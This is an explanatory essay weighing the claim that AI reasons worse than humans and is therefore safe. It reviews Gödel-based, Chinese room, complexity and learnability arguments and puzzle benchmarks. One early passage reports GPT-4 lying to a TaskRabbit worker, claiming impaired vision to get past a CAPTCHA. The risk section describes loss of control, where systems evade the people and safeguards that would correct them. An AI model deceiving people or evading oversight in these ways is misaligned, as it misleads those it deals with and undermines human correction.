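# Is AI reasoning inherently inferior to human reasoning, and would that make AI safe?

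## The claim and its two steps

Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) will always reason worse than humans and therefore cannot seriously endanger them. Similar views are older than the computer. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and Alan Turing answered her and several other doubters of thinking machines in 1950. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) traces present-day objections back to both. The dispute became public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

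Experts have not settled the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers and engineers on whether they agreed with nine statements. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The sample is small and partly self-selected (about one in ten of those invited replied), but the overlap suggests that "is AI dangerous?" combines questions that people answer separately.

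### The form of the argument

Written out in full, the claim has a premise, an inference and a conclusion:

- Premise: AI reasoning is inherently inferior to human reasoning.
- Inference: what reasons worse than we do cannot seriously endanger us.
- Conclusion: AI cannot seriously endanger us.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both steps are. The first step is that every AI system reasons worse than people do, and the second is that nothing that reasons worse than people can seriously endanger them. It follows that no AI system can seriously endanger people. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one of the steps, and should say which. Refuting a step removes one reason to think AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since machines might reason better than people and still be harmless for some other reason.

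*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, likewise divides the opposite argument, that AI is dangerous, into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to deny one of the two, and the paper describes four ways to do so. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming that powerful (a "technical plateau"), humanity may ban the research, powerful systems may have goals that lead them to leave us alone, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

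Only the technical plateau resembles the claim that machines reason too badly to be dangerous, and the resemblance is partial. The three philosophers call an AI "extremely powerful" if it has whatever capabilities it takes to threaten human survival, however its reasoning compares with that of humans. To get from inferior reasoning to a technical plateau, one must also infer that inferior reasoners lack those capabilities. The philosophers also describe a danger that doesn't require superior machines, in which millions of roughly human-level systems control weapons and large parts of the economy. That scenario still assumes near parity with humans, so it counts against the inference without refuting it.

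### What the terms mean

Much of the current debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. To write an answer, the finished model predicts a fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers also train the model to answer and to act, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer and partly, in fields such as mathematics and coding, by rewarding answers that a computer confirms are correct.

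An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps by itself towards a goal. The model writes an instruction, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes an early case. Researchers told GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to get past a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps programs out of websites) by hiring a human. Although nobody had told it to lie, the model pretended to be a person with impaired vision, and a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit helped it get past the test.

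Reasoning means using what is known to draw conclusions and choose steps towards a goal. To decide whether an AI's reasoning makes it dangerous, we have to judge that reasoning by its results. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings cites, argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models contain nothing capable of supporting experience. She may well be right about experience, but a program that finds and exploits a hole in a bank's software does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

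Intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case nobody can say that one mind has more of it than another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this worry, which they take from the philosopher David Chalmers. Sceptics use it to argue against the idea of superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly everything. But it applies equally to the premise that AI reasoning will always be inferior to ours, which also needs a common scale. The abilities of current systems do appear uneven. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* quotes a finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems can excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

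Serious danger means a real chance of death or lasting loss for very many people, up to the loss of human control over the future. If lesser harms counted, the conclusion would already be false because, as Yampolskiy notes, AI well short of human intelligence can do harm through privacy violations, discrimination and automated crime. The conclusion would be much easier to defend if only human extinction counted. Serious danger also includes what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call "catastrophe", in which AI systems kill millions of people or more.

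### Three versions of the premise

The claim that machines reason worse than humans can mean different things. The strongest version is that machines can *never* reason as well as people, because of an inherent limit that no later design, training or scale could remove. A list of failed tests could not establish this. It needs an argument from mathematics or from the nature of minds, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have offered. The argument must also show that the limit is below the human level. Yampolskiy makes this point about supposed ceilings on self-improvement, which are not reassuring if they are above the human level.

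A more modest version of the claim is that today's kind of model cannot match human reasoning. The best-known figure supporting it, reported by Brookings, comes from a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Many who hold this view have a replacement in mind. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both prominent researchers, want agents that learn from data they generate by acting in the world. Yann LeCun, who denies that training on language alone could ever approximate human intelligence, also wants machines that learn from their surroundings. These researchers don't treat the limit as inherent to AI, because they expect, or at least hope, that another approach will work.

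The "kind" in question is also hard to define. Few leading systems now learn from language alone, if that means only predicting text. Developers also reward correct answers, let models work through intermediate steps, and build them into larger systems. A limit proved for a model that only predicts text might or might not apply to the products people use.

Field's survey shows that this version of the claim settles little about danger. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, for which the survey set a high bar: AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least half of all respondents thought this without agreeing that existing methods can produce such AI.

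The weakest version is that today's models do *not yet* reason as well as people. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of the February 2026 report, agents could complete a variety of software engineering tasks with limited oversight, but could not yet manage the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. In July 2025, Brookings relied on similar observations, including that GPT-4.5, then a recent OpenAI model, made up answers about 37% of the time. The models in the Brookings piece are old by late 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on such a comparison has to repeat it with current systems.

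If machines can never match us, then today's kind cannot and today's models do not, but the weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Only the "never" version, combined with the inference from inferiority to safety, supports the unqualified statement that AI cannot seriously endanger us. The version about today's kind of model supports only the conclusion that this kind cannot, which stops being reassuring once somebody builds another kind. "Not yet" supports at most the conclusion that AI does not seriously endanger us at present. That may be a good reason for a government to spend this year's money elsewhere, which is roughly what Brookings recommends, but it does not justify permanent confidence.

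### Three types of danger

The conclusion also needs dividing, by type of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates malicious use from malfunctions, and places both unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions. It also has a heading for systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, but most of these fall short of serious danger. For a claim about reasoning, it is better to separate unreliability from loss of control, because they require such different things of the machine.

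| Type of danger | Whose aim the harm serves | What it requires of the machine's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody's | No minimum. Poor reasoning makes accidents likelier once people rely on the system for something important. |
| Misuse | A human user's | Enough skill at one task to add to what the user could do alone. The user supplies the aim and can correct mistakes. |
| Loss of control | The system's own | Enough skill to get round the people and safeguards that would correct it. Experts dispute whether this takes better reasoning than ours. |

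The inference from inferior reasoning to safety is almost backwards for accidents, because a machine that reasons badly is the one that causes them. A defender has to argue that the harm would be limited in scale. Brookings does this, arguing that when narrow systems go wrong, even dire consequences stay within a particular domain. That is a fair description of many failures, but the harm in those cases stays small because the system's task and connections are narrow, not because of how well or badly it reasons. A poor reasoner in charge of something large would lack that protection.

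Misuse does not require an AI that reasons better than people in general. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the Bengio report, describes underground markets that lower the skill an attacker needs by selling ready-made AI tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that AI's growing ability at tasks such as designing pathogens is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Both sources warn of a trend, but neither shows that a mass-casualty attack would be easy to carry out. The danger they describe would come from a person who uses AI to fill a gap in their knowledge and then does the rest of the work themselves.

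One can reply that in such cases people endanger people, and AI is merely their instrument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow for a reading like this where a weak system gives a strong terrorist group the last bit of help it needs. This is an acceptable way to attribute the danger, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI is safe, at least for anyone who wants to know whether the world is safe with the system in it.

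The inference is most appealing for loss of control, because there the machine has to prevail against people who are trying to stop it. Even so, the table's requirement depends on the particular safeguards in place. Yampolskiy argues that "just turn it off" may not be practical advice, citing computer viruses, which he counts as malevolent AI of very low capability. His example shows that a crude program can be hard to remove from the world's computers, but not that it could take control of anything important.

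### How two surveys of scepticism classify the objection

Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The premise is closest to two of the technical objections, "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans". Neither is quite the same claim, since someone could think superintelligence is impossible and still expect machines to equal people. The closest match to the whole argument is a remark that robots cannot do some basic thing, so "certainly they can't present danger to humanity". Yampolskiy lists it among objections for future work and does not analyze it.

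He answers the charge that machines originate nothing by pointing to modern systems that have done so, which is the right sort of reply. His answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible is weaker. He multiplies a tiny probability that it is possible by the infinite value of the universe. This will not persuade anyone who believes they have proved an inherent limit, because they put that probability at zero. With infinite stakes, the same calculation would also justify alarm about nearly anything.

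Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, group objections by the error they see in them. The "never" version belongs mainly under "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion" and "Negative Anthropocentricism", their term for the belief that only humans can have certain abilities. Doubts about whether current methods will scale appear under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", and the claim that advanced AI is far off appears under "Crux of Time Illusion". They compare treating AI's present mistakes as proof of permanent limits to citing a dumbwaiter's faults as proof that nobody will ever build a high-speed lift. They also reject the inference from inferiority to safety, stating that a "blind or limited AI" can still cause destructive harm.

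Both surveys are useful as catalogues of what sceptics have said, but both argue against the sceptics. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy likens denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and closes with countermeasures against it. A reader in *Yampolskiy on AI Risk Skepticism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that he is inconsistent, because he cites scientific consensus against the deniers but then dismisses the opinion of most AI researchers on the ground that majorities do not decide facts. The later survey judges objections in its headings, but filing an objection under "illusion" does not refute it.

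### Four stances

Since each step can be accepted or rejected, there are four possible positions. Those who accept both hold that AI can never seriously endanger us. Those who accept only the premise think that machines will always reason worse than people but may still do terrible harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts the reasoning of current models and still warns about them, is close to this position, though he does not claim that the limit is permanent. Those who accept only the inference think AI is safe while it reasons worse than people, and expect the danger to begin when it catches up. Brookings comes close to this view, since it treats the harm from narrow systems as limited but considers it extremely risky to build general ones while the problem of their goals is unsolved. Yampolskiy rejects both steps. He considers today's subhuman systems already hazardous in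 some domains and expects superhuman ones to be far worse.

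## Arguments that machines can never reason as well as people

Anyone arguing that machines can never reason as well as people has to identify something that human reasoning needs and no machine could have. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed a brain too complex to model, an ability to recognise truths that no program can prove, an understanding of meaning, and a living body. Two newer arguments are narrower. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims that learning human-like behaviour from data would take impossibly long, and Yann LeCun argues that language models in particular are a dead end.

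### A brain too complex to model

The fullest recent case comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, maintain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, replied to the first edition. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in eight steps, which reduce to these:

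1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems, in their technical sense, with "logic systems", whose behaviour follows explicit equations. A pendulum clock is a logic system, since its parts stay the same and a few equations give its next position. In a complex system, the elements and their interactions change over time, energy flows in and out, and the same element may behave differently in a different context. Weather, economies and living things are all complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*,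 add that faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained, and they think adequate models of complex systems are unobtainable.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. To show how these averages can differ, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who works on the mathematics of economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over time, a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Suppose four players start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two rounds. One finishes with £225,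 two with £90 and one with £36. Their average wealth has risen to about £110, although three of the four have lost money.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. Training looks for a function f that makes the average error on n known examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the difference between them. Developers want a small error on future cases. The standard guarantee that a low training error carries over to future cases assumes that the training cases and future cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so success in training doesn't guarantee success on future cases.

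Landgrebe and Smith may be right that machines have no guarantee of success when they meet something new, but that does not prove they must fail. People have no such guarantee either, and they often manage. Whether a system is ergodic is also a separate question from whether its distribution changes. In Peters's gamble the odds stay the same, and a short program can work out that nobody should keep staking everything on it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so their claim about those systems needs other support.

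The obvious objection is that the brain is physical and can handle novelty, so a machine might too. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is entirely physical. They consider two technical versions of this objection. One relies on a theorem that a large enough simple neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. They answer, correctly, that the theorem does not establish whether training would find the right network, and that it applies only when there is a fixed function to approximate.

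The other version relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that applying it would require measuring the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could do. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain atom by atom. But they weaken their case by adding that even an exact simulation of a brain would not be a predictive model of the open environment around it. Such a simulation would reason as well as the person whose brain it copied while forecasting the world no better than she does, so human-level reasoning cannot depend on a predictive model of everything the reasoner has to deal with.

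Rapaport first objects to the book's use of the word "impossible". He distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. The book needs the stronger claim, and it cites the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility it means. Turing proved that no method can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming such a method exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. It argues at length that existing methods fall short, then cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

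In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith partly concede this point. They still claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they now describe their position as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", and say they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required. This is an unproven forecast about what mathematicians can do, though it could turn out to be true.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs to emulate a brain. In his terms, one system *simulates* another if it gives the same results by any method, and *emulates* it if it also reproduces the inner process. Most AI researchers want only simulation, and they need only come within the range of human ability, which is wide. The book demands that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. Rapaport adds that every thinker has to ignore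 most of the world's detail to act, so working from an incomplete model may be a condition of intelligence. He likens Landgrebe and Smith to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and overlooks rockets.

Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument requires perfection. They reply that even a parrot looking for food deals with new situations in a way that nobody can model, even roughly. This is a better argument than the one Rapaport attacks, but it still assumes that engineers must model an ability before they can build it. That assumption is doubtful for neural networks, because training regularly produces abilities that the developers could not have written down.

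Predicting a system is also different from building another one like it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Critics can reply that although no forecast can tell us whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, a climate simulation can produce years of realistic Parisian weather. Turing (1950) gave much the same answer to an objection about the nervous system, where a small error in one signal may greatly change the next. He accepted that a digital computer could not reproduce such a system exactly, but argued that an interrogator who saw only the computer's answers could not exploit the difference.

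*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that AGI is impossible because it would have to converse, and the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically and so cannot be programmed. They did expect useful dialogue systems, but ones that fell far short of human conversation. Language models, which are mathematical models of text, have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith class them as partial models that get syntax mostly right. An anonymous reviewer on Astral Codex Ten (*Your Book Review*, 2023), who looked for the best book-length argument against world-ending AI and was left unconvinced, thought the models had already mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning. A defender of the 2019 argument can still say that real mastery of dialogue requires something more, but the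 models now do much more than the argument would have led people to expect.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that examiners keep renewing and hold back from training, because, they argue, machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. If machines passed such tests, that could count against their argument. Much of the paper is about flaws in existing tests, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that a bad test of an ability does not show that the ability is missing.

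### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of explicit rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. The theorem is about formal systems, which have starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all definite enough that a machine could check each step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

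Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. He reasoned that a machine follows definite rules, so everything it can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a G that it cannot produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

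Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has its own G. Programming the machine to keep adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule must generate them and Gödel's method applies to that rule too. Lucas describes the contest as a game in which his opponent proposes a specific machine and he finds something it cannot do.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book contains a version he considered stronger. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I trust that reasoning, so I conclude that whatever F proves is true, and that the same holds if I add the supposition "I am F" to it. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, which I can now see is true but which the enlarged system cannot prove. This contradicts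 the assumption that F captured everything I could work out, including what follows from the supposition, so I am not F. Penrose inferred that something in the physics of the brain, perhaps connected with quantum gravity, does what no computer can do. If he is right, a device that used the same physics might escape the limit, though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent. We can be fairly confident of this for a few lines of textbook arithmetic, but nobody could check it for a system as complicated as a human mind. Gödel's second theorem also shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if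 our minds were such systems, we could not prove ours either. Our minds may also be inconsistent. Lucas reports a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that human beings are inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

Lucas anticipated the objection that people are inconsistent and answered it at length. He argues that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policy. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people withdraw a claim when someone shows them that it contradicts another. We can resolve not to tolerate contradictions, and he thinks we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible at all.

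This is a fair description of how careful people behave, but resolving to remove contradictions is different from having none. Lucas mentions that naive set theory, which once seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers made a related objection to Penrose, that the contradiction in his argument comes from supposing we can know our own reasoning to be entirely sound, whether or not we are machines. The theorem is also hard to apply to today's AI, because a language model's output is not limited to statements it has proved. It produces claims on informal grounds, some of them wrong, and can repeat Gödel's reasoning and declare a given G true, much as a student would. If we treat all its claims as the theorems of one formal system, that system is almost certainly inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem then implies no limit on what the model can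 claim.

Turing had answered the "mathematical objection" eleven years before Lucas wrote. He preferred to discuss his own result of the 1930s, which concerns machines directly. It shows that for any machine that answers questions, there are certain yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines that it must get wrong or never answer. His short reply was that people only assert, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He accepted that people genuinely feel superior when they catch a machine out, but he pointed out that they often give wrong answers themselves, and that other machines might be cleverer than the person who caught out this one.

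In his answer to Turing, Lucas asks only whether a mind could be a machine, not which of the two is better. He agrees that machines are superior in some respects and calls the question that defeats them niggling, even trivial, but one such question is enough for his argument. He repeated the qualification in 1990, saying that he offers no simple proof that minds are "inherently better than machines" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

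In the best-known mathematical argument against thinking machines, Lucas does not claim that machine reasoning is inferior overall. Even if his argument is correct, a machine might still surpass us at chemistry, military strategy and most of mathematics. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated machine might stop being predictable and begin "to have a mind of its own". He would no longer call it a machine, but it would still exist, whatever it was called.

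### Meaning and the body

John Searle's Chinese room is probably the most famous argument in the philosophy of AI. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes. The rulebook is so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too handles symbols by their shape. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the results.

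Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. Other critics suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle replies that the cameras would just supply more symbols. Philosophers have debated these arguments for over forty years.

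The danger from AI does not depend on whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right, because the thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers. The argument would limit what a program can understand, but not what it can do. Searle also did not think that all machines were incapable of thought. Rapaport quotes him as saying that our bodies, with our brains, are machines. He rejected the idea that a program could produce a mind merely by running.

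People disagree in the same way about language models. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes people who accept that these models have passed Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation, but deny on Searle's grounds that the models are intelligent. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, say that language models already have human-level intelligence. The two sides can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

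Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, made a claim about performance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill depends on having a body and on growing up among human practices. In his view, a good driver or chess player sees at once what matters in a situation, without consulting rules, and this ability relies on background experience that nobody has fully put into words. AI researchers of the time were trying to write such knowledge down as facts and rules. Dreyfus predicted that they would never finish, because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it.

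This has held up well as a criticism of 1970s AI. Researchers found common sense extremely hard to write down, and the field largely moved on to neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus took networks more seriously than he had taken rule-based programs, but in a later edition he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared our needs, our emotions and a body like ours. That would be a limit on machines without bodies like ours, and a robot might overcome it.

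Chess also suggests that a machine may not need human skills to match human results. Dreyfus was right that strong players do not calculate their way through millions of positions, but IBM's Deep Blue did, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An argument that machines cannot do something the way people do it therefore leaves open whether they can do it by other means.

In a 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make an argument descended from Dreyfus's. They say that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and underlies our more intellectual abilities, and that a machine could never acquire it because no suitable training data could exist. But a robot can generate its own data by acting and observing the results, so it isn't obvious why such data must remain out of reach, even though nobody can download a lifetime of balancing, grasping and reading faces.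 And if practical intelligence does underlie our more intellectual abilities, a system without it should do badly at intellectual work, which we can test.

### A claimed proof that learning would take too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues claim to prove mathematically that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by learning from data. They accept that a program with human-like abilities may exist in principle, but argue that finding it would take too long. They don't say that thinking is something other than computation, and most of them study the mind with computational models.

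The proof concerns an imaginary engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution that pairs situations with the things a human might do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a given length, that picks human-like behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for this task would also solve the problem of distinguishing data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists have shown that, under standard assumptions, this second problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could cope with large cases. The engineer's task must therefore be intractable too.

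Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, disputed the proof later that year. His main objection is that it relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The intractable problem is hard because it allows any distribution, including ones contrived to defeat every learner. Human behaviour follows a particular, highly structured distribution or family of distributions, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard cases. He argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" with mathematical precision and accounting for actual learning systems' built-in tendencies to favour some kinds of pattern over others.

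The objection defeats the proof as it stands. Language models already predict human text far better than chance, so text, at least, cannot be one of the hopeless cases. Rapaport makes the same general point against Landgrebe and Smith. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is thought to be intractable in general, but people solve many versions of it.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that learn to behave like people from examples of human behavior. If developers also reward a system for correct answers in mathematics and programming, it might become very good at both without becoming human-like, and the proof would not rule that out.

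### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that AI was dumber than a cat. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan. He thought that the language models of the day had none of these and would not gain them by being made larger.

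One of LeCun's reasons is that language models learn from much less data than young children do. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, more than a person could read in a hundred thousand years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much. He concludes that most of what we know about the world comes from observing it and not from language. But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and reason as well as anyone else. LeCun can answer that they learn about the world by touch and movement, but then his argument no longer depends much on the number of bytes.

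He also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one fragment at a time, and that predicting words is the wrong task. He proposes a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than every pixel. Such a system could predict the results of several possible actions and choose the one that best serves its goal. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found a company that would build such systems.

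LeCun expects such designs to succeed, so anyone who quotes him to support the view that AI will *never* match us has misread him. Developers have added images, stored notes and tools to the language models he criticised, so tests are needed to show how much the limit matters even for them.

### What each argument would prove

| Argument | What it would prove if sound | Would the limit be inherent to machines? | Would it limit results? |
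|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | No engineered machine can equal human intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Lucas and Penrose | No computer can do everything a mind can do | Yes, for computers | For Lucas, on questions he calls trivial; for Penrose, more widely |
| Searle | Running a program is not enough for understanding | Yes, for programs alone | No |
| Dreyfus | Explicit rules cannot reproduce skilled judgement | No | Yes |
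| Van Rooij and colleagues | Nobody can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data | Only for machines that learn in this way | Yes |
| LeCun | Language models cannot reach human-level intelligence | No | Yes |

To show that machines can never reason as well as people, an argument must identify an inherent limit that affects results and keeps machines below the human level across reasoning in general. Only Landgrebe and Smith clearly offer such an argument, but they have not proved its key step, which extends a claim about existing mathematics to any mathematics we could have. Their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, relies on the further inference that AI is safe if it can never match human reasoning.

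None of these replies shows that machines *will* come to reason as well as people. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten treats as open both whether a computer can emulate general intelligence and whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems. While these questions remain open, the best evidence about machine reasoning is what the machines can do.

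## What tests show about machine and human reasoning

If machines had an inherent limit below the human level, their test scores would rise for a while, then level off below human scores and stay there even when developers changed the design, the training or the amount of computing power. A single low score doesn't show such a limit, because a later model may pass the same test. The evidence has to come from giving the same test to different models over time.

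A test score may overstate a model's reasoning ability because the model met similar questions during training, or understate it because some questions have no correct answer. Once machines do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), researchers usually write a harder one. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces one such test, calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence a moving target that makes new versions necessary. Researchers can write a test that machines fail as long as they can think of something machines fail at, so the existence of such a test is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

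### Puzzles on which accuracy collapses

The best-known evidence for a limit on AI reasoning comes from a paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present. A program checked every move in 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

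Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size, which differed between models, it dropped to almost zero. Near that size the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method to carry out made little difference. The length of the solution also didn't predict which puzzles they would find hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, made about a hundred correct moves in a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had probably seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training, because these are rare on the web. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers.

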